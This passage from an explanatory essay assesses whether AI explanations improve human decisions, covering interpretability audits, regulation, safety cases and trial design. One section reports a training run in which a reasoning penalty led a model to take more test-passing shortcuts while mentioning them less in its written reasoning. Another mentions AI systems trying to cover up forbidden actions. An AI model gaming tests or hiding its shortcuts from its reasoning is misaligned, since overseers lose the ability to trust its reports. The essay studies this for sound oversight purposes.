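That figure is a kind of fidelity score, and it doesn't show whether the descriptions help an auditor. In the audit, which was a better test, agents with the tool found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than the comparison agents. They could succeed without the training data that had caused it, and the tool's developers had not used that data either, so it can't explain those successes.

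This is much better evidence for an interpretability tool than the 2025 exercise, though it concerns only one model with one planted objective. Researchers usually make planted faults strong enough to be worth finding, whereas accidental faults may be weaker, more numerous and harder to describe.

### Faults that nobody planted

The same tool also helped researchers trace a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that it had been treating the user as a Russian speaker well before then. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

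This case comes close to what Orgad and colleagues ask for because it involves a real model, a specific fault and an obvious repair. To establish that the faulty data was the cause, a developer could retrain the model with corrected data and count how often it still switched languages. The explanation could also be compared with a simpler method, a program that searches the training data for English prompts with foreign-language responses. That program would probably have found the same examples if anyone had thought to run it, so the explanation may have been valuable mainly because it gave someone the idea to look for them.

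Ideas from this tool need checking because its descriptions can include false statements. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description might wrongly state that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. In their case studies, they used other methods, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the training data, to confirm what the descriptions suggested.

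False leads take time to check, so a fair account of the tool's value would include them as well as the successes that researchers choose to write up.

#### What the laboratories do now

Leading laboratories have moved towards practical uses of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

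Developers examine models' internal activity partly because Anthropic's models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less by reading what a model writes. They also need to work out why AI systems have been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's team considers its tools for translating internal activity into text useful, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

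Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems, with practical tests to measure progress.

These changes are evidence of what experienced researchers expect to be useful. They don't show how many faults the tools have found, or how many the same people would have found by other means. Incident investigations could provide some of this missing evidence if a second team investigated the same incident without access to the model's internals, and neither team saw the other's conclusions until both had finished.

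### When training changes the explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of problems. The text serves as an explanation because it seems to show how the model reached its answer, but it can become misleading if training rewards reasoning that looks good.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

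| | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

There were more signs of shortcuts than before, but a developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was mostly solved. If shortcuts increased in proportion to these signs, the number left out of the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

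In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the fall in these mentions. It is weaker evidence about why the shortcuts themselves became more common, which might have happened without the penalty.

Google could detect the problem because it examined both the solutions and the reasoning. A developer who relies on explanations to find faults needs an independent check like this, and should be careful about training a model to give explanations that people like. The insulin system in Shanghai carries a similar risk because its designers penalised explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge.

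### Understanding that has no use yet

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its uses. David Bau argued in his 2025 essay *In Defense of Curiosity* that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful actions, so researchers should follow their curiosity.

The history of the field gives some support to the view that research on explanations can be valuable before it has a tested application. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which each pattern in the text calls up some stored content. They recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways of editing what a model has learned without fully retraining it. Requiring a tested application in 2021 would have meant rejecting the work that made these methods possible.

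Orgad and colleagues largely accept this argument. They want researchers to track what their findings make possible, but don't require every project to have an immediate use. That seems reasonable, though examples like this one are easier to remember than the many findings that produced nothing useful, so they can't show how often research driven by curiosity turns out to be useful.

Bau's argument is about which research to support. It does not justify a company's claim that its explanations have already made a product more reliable, because the company can test that claim now.

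Trying to use a finding can also show whether it is true. Suppose a researcher believes that a neuron controls whether a model's film reviews are positive or negative. If the researcher is right, changing the neuron should change a review's tone but not its facts about the film. If the facts change too, the neuron affects more than tone, and a developer who used it to adjust the tone would introduce new errors.

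## What regulators and safety arguments accept as evidence

Regulators and standards bodies have written rules and guidance about explanations that affect companies selling AI systems for hospitals, banks or aircraft. A requirement for an explanation can mean that the explanation must exist, be accurate, be understood by people, or improve performance. None of the texts below requires a company to show that adding an explanation improves decisions.

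### NIST's four principles

The US standards agency NIST separates these demands most clearly. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that some systems need no explanation. For the rest, they propose four principles:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended users understand the explanation.
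- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even the made-up charts in the Vienna triage study would arguably meet it. The third is what most researchers call fidelity. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong decision.

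The principle of knowledge limits comes closest to protecting users. A program that identifies birds should not name a species when someone shows it an apple. But a system can refuse doubtful cases without explaining anything, and refusing too many makes it useless. The principles also do not cover how people use a system, so a developer could meet all four without knowing whether it improves anyone's decisions.

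### The EU AI Act

Most requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and exam grading, and some products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The *provider* develops the system, and the *deployer*, for example a hospital, uses it.

Article 13, in the European Commission's published text, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Some providers may therefore have to supply performance figures but not explanations.

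Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Interpretation tools appear only as an example of what might help. Being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it, and a provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. In several experiments, explanations made people accept more wrong advice, and Article 14 does not expressly require providers to check for this.

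The Act says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so an assessor could reasonably ask for a test in which overseers face wrong outputs. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, the Act has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, and human oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain. Evidence that the model is accurate is therefore not enough to show that people can oversee it effectively.

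In the European Commission's text, only Article 86 gives anyone a right to an explanation. It covers people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be listed in Annex III and not be for critical infrastructure. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

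This is a different kind of explanation from a list of SHAP scores. A bank might tell an applicant that the application went to a loan officer because of the model's score, and that the officer refused it because of two missed payments. The bank might be able to explain the decision this way without knowing how the model computed the score.

#### When these duties apply

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The Commission may also limit the duties in these articles for some products, including medical devices, where the law specific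 to that product protects people equally well.

The postponement does not mention Article 86, which as worded has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Few people therefore seem able to use the new right before December 2027.

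### Aviation and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no binding requirements on AI explanations yet. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which sets out what the agency expects to ask of applicants. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the new framework to existing aviation rules.

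*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the opening chapters of the third issue, explains that EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability means giving the system's user the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment, which for a pilot in flight does not include a full account of a neural network. Development explainability means giving engineers, certifiers and accident investigators the technical view they need.

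The second issue, from 2024, sets objectives for operational explainability. Applicants should ensure that explanations are clear and valid, and that they let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA described that issue as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

EASA treats explanations as one part of a larger body of evidence. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, it suggests asking applicants whether their validation covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how they have dealt with explanations and training, and whether the role they expect people to play is realistic (EASA, 2026). It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

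The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view of medical devices. In 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles for good machine-learning practice that emphasise the performance of the "Human-AI team" over that of the model alone. In their 2024 principles on transparency, also non-binding, the three regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic.

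The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes a test in which representative users carry out a device's critical tasks under realistic conditions. It recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If a confusing display causes one user in five to make an error, a test with 15 people has about a 96% chance of revealing the error at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁵). The same test could not detect a two-percentage-point drop in diagnostic accuracy caused by an explanation.

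Both regulators may ask for less evidence when someone can check the software's output. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification, its term for formal approval, if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs.

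This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people check an answer. But EASA requires somebody to actually check, whereas the American condition requires only that the clinician be able to. The difference matters because, in Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a prose explanation opened fewer of the documents they could have used to check the AI's verdict.

| Text | Must an explanation exist? | Must it be accurate? | Must people understand it? | Must it improve performance? |
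| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST principles (voluntary) | Yes, for explainable systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "Where applicable" | Instructions must be correct | Deployers must be able to interpret the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not necessarily | Not stated | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | No, but oversight must be effective |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | Not stated | Yes, "clear and meaningful" | No |
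| EASA concept paper (not binding) | Where the user needs one | Yes | Yes | No, but the system must perform safely |
| FDA principles and guidance (not binding) | "When available" | Not separately | Users must understand the device's information | No, but the team's performance matters |

### Safety cases

A developer who has to show that a system performs safely can write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim, such as "this model does not endanger patients on these wards", and breaks it into smaller claims. It then gives evidence for each one and explains why the evidence supports the claim, so a reader can see which evidence is missing or weak.

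*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) examines where explanations fit into such a case. Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a specification, but nobody can write a complete one for a model that learns its rules from data. An explanation can partly fill the gap by showing which rules the model has learned. The article demonstrates this on a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator, and places the results in a safety argument. It concludes that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient.

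Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The model's safety case might rest on four claims.

| Claim | What explanations can contribute | What else the hospital needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model uses clinically sensible inputs | Attribution scores across many past cases | Tests that alter the inputs and rerun the model |
| The model is accurate for this hospital's patients | Clues about where it may fail | Missed cases and false alarms in recent records |
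| Nurses respond well to its warnings | Nothing directly | Nurses' responses to right and wrong warnings |
| Patients are not harmed | Nothing directly | Patients' outcomes with and without the model |

For the first claim, the developer finds that the time of the last blood test has a large effect on the model's output. Doctors tend to order tests at night when they are already worried, so the model has learned to warn when doctors already suspect a problem. It would look accurate on past records, but its warnings would become unreliable if the hospital started routine tests at night. The developer removes the test time from the inputs and retrains the model.

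Caruana and colleagues described an actual case of this kind in 2015. Models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, but some of them could have died if a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to send home. The pattern would have improved the model's score on held-out records. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data.

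The fourth claim needs other evidence. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 patients on the wards deteriorate, and nurses without the model notice 40 of them in time. The retrained model warns about 35 of the 50, and the nurses respond to every warning. But they now rely on the model and make fewer rounds, so they notice only 2 of the 15 patients it misses. They reach 37 patients in time, three fewer than before, although every attribution score still points to a sensible input such as breathing rate or blood pressure.

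The first claim also has a weakness, because clinicians decide what counts as sensible and may reject a pattern that is real but unfamiliar, as Nagendran and colleagues feared with the sepsis model. In a safety case, an odd input is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a fault.

### A right to reasons or protection through testing

Some researchers would put nearly all the effort into measuring performance. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that present explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. Like Rudin, they object that a heatmap shows which parts of the input the model used but not how it used them. They recommend rigorous validation, both where the model was developed and elsewhere, and caution against making explanations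 a condition of use. They still consider explanations useful for finding a model's faults and auditing it.

Medicine already works this way in part. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have shown that it does.

Jabbour and colleagues later found that explanations did not adequately protect clinicians from a biased model, which supports this view. Senoner and colleagues found gains from heatmaps, which counts against a strong version of the view, but they used the kind of testing that Ghassemi and colleagues want.

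A well-tested model may still do no good, which is a harder problem for the validation view. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. On recordings of past calls, the system recognised more, and did so faster. In a randomised trial, though, dispatchers who got its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who didn't. Those who got the alerts rarely acted on them adequately, even though they knew how well the system had performed.

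One possible reason is that the alerts came without explanations, so dispatchers could not easily judge them. Another is that even a good detector raises many false alarms, because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and the system catches 85 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then produces 198 false alarms, and 70% of its alerts are wrong. An explanation might help dispatchers tell real cardiac arrests from false alarms, or it might delay treatment. The trial didn't include explanations, so it can't show which effect they would have.

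Amann and colleagues sensibly conclude that each system needs its own assessment of whether explanations would add anything. The case also shows that validating a model has to include the people who use it, because testing on recordings alone would have made the system look successful.

BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who do not know why they were refused credit, insurance or a job cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. This argument for a right to explanation doesn't depend on any of the results above, and validation doesn't solve the problem it raises. If validation shows that a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants, the bank can expect about 500 mistakes among 10,000 decisions, but a particular applicant still can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

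The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right of this kind for some automated decisions. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the practical effect of Article 86. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR right in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

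Ghassemi and colleagues ask whether a doctor treats a patient better, while BEUC asks whether a customer can contest a refusal, so both can be right. A hospital can reasonably leave out an explanation that makes its doctors less accurate and still owe patients an account of how it reached a decision. Patients' right to reasons doesn't justify showing a doctor a heatmap, because the heatmap doesn't give patients any reasons.

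Explanations given as a right also need testing, but against their own purpose. A bank could show volunteers a set of refusals, some based on planted errors such as another person's debt, and count how many errors they find with and without the explanation. Fidelity matters more here than it does for a doctor or a fraud analyst, because an applicant who is told that income was the reason, when the model relied on a debt that wasn't theirs, will spend the appeal arguing about income instead of the debt.

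## How to gather the evidence: a study plan with numbers

A company can test whether its explanations improve decisions even where no rule requires it. The retailer in the fraud example could start with calculations on old payments, move on to a simulation with its own analysts, and finish with a randomised rollout. The early stages are cheap but can do little more than rule an explanation out, so the retailer would need the rollout to show that the explanation works in daily use.

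### The claim and the gain that would matter

The retailer might claim that adding explanations to the model's scores raises its analysts' accuracy on uncertain payments from 87% to at least 88%.

Whether a one-point gain in accuracy is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. In the earlier example, a missed fraud cost $300 and blocking an honest customer cost $80, so ten fewer mistakes in 1,000 reviews would save between $800 and $3,000. The main expense is the analysts' time. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, a review took 51 seconds on average with the score alone and 58 to 67 seconds with a real explanation. At the upper end, the extra 16 seconds per review adds about four and a half hours over 1,000 reviews, or roughly $180 at $40 an hour.

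But as the earlier example showed, accuracy can improve while the total cost of mistakes rises. If the explanations lead analysts to block 20 fewer honest customers but miss 10 more frauds, the analysts make 10 fewer mistakes and the retailer is $1,400 worse off. The claim therefore needs a second condition, that the total cost of mistakes does not rise.

### Checks on old payments

Estimating the best achievable accuracy from past payments shows whether a one-point gain is possible. Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot in which people decide without explanations. The pilot also shows what the analysts miss, so the designers can choose an explanation that supplies it.

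The retailer should also check fidelity, because a trial of a faulty explanation is little evidence of how a sound one would perform. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used a version of the deletion test that avoids impossible inputs. They replaced the inputs that SHAP ranked highest with values that occur in real data and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. The retailer could do the same by replacing a payment's delivery country and card age with those of other real payments. If the score moves no more than when the retailer replaces randomly chosen inputs, the explanation has picked out the wrong inputs.

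### What the analysts see

The simulation needs four conditions. Analysts see the payment data alone, the data with the model's score, the score with its explanation, or the score with an empty explanation.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- |
| Score only against no AI | The value of the prediction |
| Score and explanation against score only | The explanation effect |
| Score and explanation against score and empty explanation | The value of what the explanation reveals |
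| Score and empty explanation against score only | The effect of having something extra to read |

The empty explanation has to be believable. Amarasinghe and colleagues used two dummy explanations. One listed randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp. The analysts noticed that these were uninformative and rated the quality of the information much lower than when they had no explanation, although the data and the score were still on the screen. A bland sentence that is true of every uncertain payment, such as "Several details of this payment affected its score", would be a better dummy. It should have the same length and position as the real explanation.

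The arm without explanations should also be as good as the retailer can make it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles, found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by 20%. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. If the retailer can show well-calibrated confidence scores, it should do so in every arm with a score. Otherwise the arm with explanations might do better only because the explanations hint at how sure the model is.

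### A rival to the explanation

Telling analysts how often the model was right on similar past cases can also help them decide when to trust it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with people judging whether someone earned more than $80,000. They trained a decision tree to predict when the model would be wrong. The tree sorted cases into groups, and for each new case the screen showed the model's accuracy on that case's group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

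The experiment had 272 online participants. Each did 10 practice cases and 40 real ones, and learned the correct answer after each case. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

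The last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. But Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately, so the fairer comparison is with the people who saw only the prediction. People shown accuracy on similar cases scored 2.5 points higher than those people, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 6, calculated from the reported standard errors. People shown confidence scored 3.5 points higher, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

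Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw lessons for doctors from what appears to be the same experiment. They write that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 report doesn't support this, because people with either kind of information were more likely to follow the AI in those cases than people who saw only its prediction. They were less likely to follow it when it was wrong and the figure on the screen was low, which is where such information ought to help. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the lessons for doctors are still untested.

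The model's accuracy on similar cases is worth testing in a separate study arm. This figure gives no reasons for the model's output, but it may be the information that makes some explanations useful. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations by similar cases supported decisions better than feature attributions did. People tended to notice whether the AI had been wrong about the two examples on the screen. If that was what helped them, a single accuracy percentage might help as much and take less time to read. A retailer that tests its explanations only against the bare score could end up paying for SHAP charts when the accuracy figure would have helped its analysts more.

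### Which payments, and how much practice

An analyst who reviews 40 payments with a model that is right 88% of the time will see about five mistakes, too few to show whether explanations help analysts catch them. The simulation should therefore include more, perhaps 10 in every 40. These should be mistakes the model really made, because if the researchers reversed some of its correct outputs, the explanations would no longer match the advice.

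The retailer then has to convert the results back to the normal mix. In the example at the start, analysts with only a prediction accepted 94.3% of correct advice and overruled 33.3% of incorrect advice. With explanations, analysts accepted 96.6% of correct advice and overruled 25% of incorrect advice.

| Share of wrong advice | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12%, as in normal work | 87.0% | 88.0% |
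| 25%, as in the simulation | 79.1% | 78.7% |

The analysts behave identically in both rows, but the raw simulation result makes explanations look slightly harmful. Weighting right advice at 88% and wrong advice at 12% recovers the true gain of one point. The weighted figure is still only a guide, because analysts who see many mistakes may become more cautious than they would be at work.

All arms also need the same amount of practice, with the correct answer shown after each payment, because people may need this feedback to learn from explanations. The analysts who worked with Amarasinghe and colleagues said their normal job includes regular reviews of their performance and of particular mistakes, which the experiment lacked. The researchers suggest giving each arm a training period followed by a performance review, then counting only the later decisions.

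The order of the arms matters because people's behaviour changes during a study. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that reviews got faster with practice. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, all the analysts worked first without the score, then with it, and then with one explanation after another. They were slower with SHAP, the first explanation, than with the random dummy near the end. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. Giving each analyst the arms in a random order would keep such changes from favouring any one arm.

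### What to measure

A fraud score is neither right nor wrong until the retailer chooses a cut-off, so the plan has to name one, for example that any score above 560 counts as advice to block the payment. Each arm then gets five results:

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct |
| Cost of mistakes | $300 for each missed fraud plus $80 for each honest customer blocked, per 1,000 reviews |
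| Over-reliance | Share of wrong advice that the analyst follows |
| Under-reliance | Share of right advice that the analyst overrules |
| Time | Average seconds per review, including any follow-up |

Follow-up time matters because analysts can refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, who will usually get it right but may need ten minutes. If the retailer counted referred payments as correct and ignored the extra time, an explanation that made analysts refer everything would look perfect. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, showing the score saved 28 seconds per review. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer referrals, based on their estimate of ten minutes per referral.

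Nguyen and colleagues show why the results must be split by whether the model was right. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones, six of which were wrong. Everyone saw the system's verdict. One group also had a dashboard of explanations, and another could ask a chatbot for them.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
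| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong first answer corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answer kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The chatbot's users almost always gave up a correct answer when the system disagreed with it, and their 71% accuracy is about what they would have scored by accepting every verdict from the system. Accuracy alone would hide this and make both kinds of explanation look successful.

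For the last two rows of the table, people have to answer before they see the advice, which a fraud analyst would not normally do. Committing to an answer may change how people treat advice. In the staged experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. The retailer could collect first answers in the simulation but not in the rollout.

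### How many decisions

The number of decisions depends mostly on how small a difference the retailer wants to detect. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

*m* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *m* is the number of decisions in each arm, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance that the trial reports a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

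To tell 80% (analysts alone) from 88% (analysts with explained AI), the retailer needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064, or about 325 decisions in each arm. To tell 87% from 88%, it needs 7.84 × (0.1131 + 0.1056) / 0.0001, or about 17,150. This one-point difference, the effect of the explanation, is an eighth of the size and takes over 50 times as many decisions to detect. With 500 decisions in each arm, Amarasinghe and colleagues could reliably detect a gain of about 6 points, so they would probably have missed a real gain of one point.

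The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same analyst are not. A careful analyst is more likely than average to get each payment right, so 40 decisions by one analyst carry less information than one decision by each of 40 analysts. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if an analyst's decisions are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are all the same. If whole analysts go into one arm or the other, the retailer must multiply the number of decisions by

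1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*

where *n* is the number of decisions per analyst. With 40 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. The trial then needs about 50,600 decisions in each arm, or 1,265 analysts, which is 2,530 analysts for two arms. The 0.05 is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. A correlation of 0.02 would bring the number down to about 760 analysts per arm, and 0.10 would raise it to about 2,100. The pilot can supply a better estimate.

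### Letting analysts be their own comparison

Few retailers have 2,530 fraud analysts. A crossover design needs far fewer because each analyst works one period with explanations and one without, in random order, so a careful analyst raises the accuracy of both arms equally.

The saving depends on how consistent analysts are over time. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, distinguish the correlation between decisions in the same period, *ρ*, from the correlation between the same analyst's decisions in different periods, *η*. The multiplier becomes 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* − *nη*. With 40 decisions in each period and *ρ* at 0.05, the numbers are:

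| Correlation between periods (*η*) | Multiplier | Analysts in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (analysts equally good in both periods) | 0.95 | 407 |
| 0.04 | 1.35 | 579 |
| 0.025 | 1.95 | 836 |
| 0 (no consistency between periods) | 2.95 | 1,265 |

In the bottom row, the trial needs half as many analysts as before only because each does twice as many reviews, so the crossover doesn't reduce the total number of reviews.

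Four hundred analysts is still too many for most retailers. A much smaller simulation can't detect a one-point gain in overall accuracy, but it can show whether explanations make analysts miss more of the model's mistakes. To detect a fall from 33% to 25% in the share of wrong advice that analysts overrule, the retailer needs about 460 pieces of wrong advice in each arm. If each analyst reviews 40 payments in each arm, 10 of them with wrong advice, that takes about 46 analysts.

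A retailer with only 20 analysts could have each of them review about 815 payments with explanations and 815 without. In a crossover with periods that long, though, small changes in an analyst's performance between periods greatly increase the sample needed. If *η* were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the sample-size multiplier would be about 9. The retailer can avoid this by deciding at random for each payment whether to show the explanation, because a good or bad week then affects both arms equally.

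Switching so often causes contamination, which means that people in the comparison arm are exposed to what the trial is testing. An analyst who learns from the explanations that the model overrates night-time orders will also use that knowledge on payments without explanations. Both arms then improve, so the effect of the explanations looks smaller than it is. In a crossover with long periods, the same problem appears as carryover from one period to the next. A break between periods, called a washout, can give a drug time to leave the body, but it won't remove what an analyst has learned. If the retailer believes that explanations work mainly by teaching, it should have some analysts work without them for the whole trial and accept that this requires a larger sample.

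### The silent run and the rollout

If the simulation shows no serious harm, the next stage is a silent run. The system scores live payments and generates explanations, but stores them without showing anyone. The retailer can then check whether live data reach the model correctly, whether explanations arrive before the analyst has to decide, and whether they still pass the fidelity test. It can also measure how accurate its analysts are before anything changes.

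The retailer can also use the silent run to work out how to score blocked payments, since it may never learn whether a blocked customer was honest. Senior analysts could investigate a random sample of blocked payments without knowing which arm each came from. At ten minutes per payment, investigating 500 from each arm would take about 83 hours per arm.

The rollout needs only the arms that the retailer might keep: the score alone, the score with the explanation, and perhaps the score with the accuracy on similar cases. Comparing two arms takes about 34,300 reviews if payments are randomised individually, which is realistic for a large retailer. The retailer that worked with Amarasinghe and colleagues supplied records of 231,362 payments from eight weeks, and about 15% of its payments fall in the range that analysts review. That comes to about 34,000 reviews in eight weeks, or more if the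 records omit some of its payments.

A trial of this size can also refute the claim. If explanations make no difference, the 95% interval for their effect will extend about 0.7 points either side of the estimate, and the trial has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of one point.

If contamination is a serious worry, or the software can only be switched on for a whole team, the retailer can use a stepped-wedge design. Every team starts without explanations, and the teams get them at different times, in random order:

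| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A | Score only | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| Team B | Score only | Score only | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| Team C | Score only | Score only | Score only | Explained | Explained |
| Team D | Score only | Score only | Score only | Score only | Explained |

Managers like this design because every team gets the new tool and none has to give it back. But more teams have explanations in later months, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of explanations with other changes over time. Analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the pressure to work quickly varies over the year, for example around Black Friday. The analysis therefore has to compare teams within the same month, and with only four teams that comparison is weak.

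For a design this complicated, power is often easier to estimate by simulation than with a formula. *Empirical Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Crossover Studies* uses simulation for trials in 20 intensive care units. A computer generates 1,000 simulated trials with a known effect, and the power is the share of those trials that detect the effect.

### Fixing the plan in advance

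With several arms and five measures, the retailer could easily find one favourable result by chance. It guards against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the claim, the main comparison, the number of decisions, the analysis and the stopping rule before the rollout starts. The main comparison should be the explained score against the score alone, with everything else labelled secondary.

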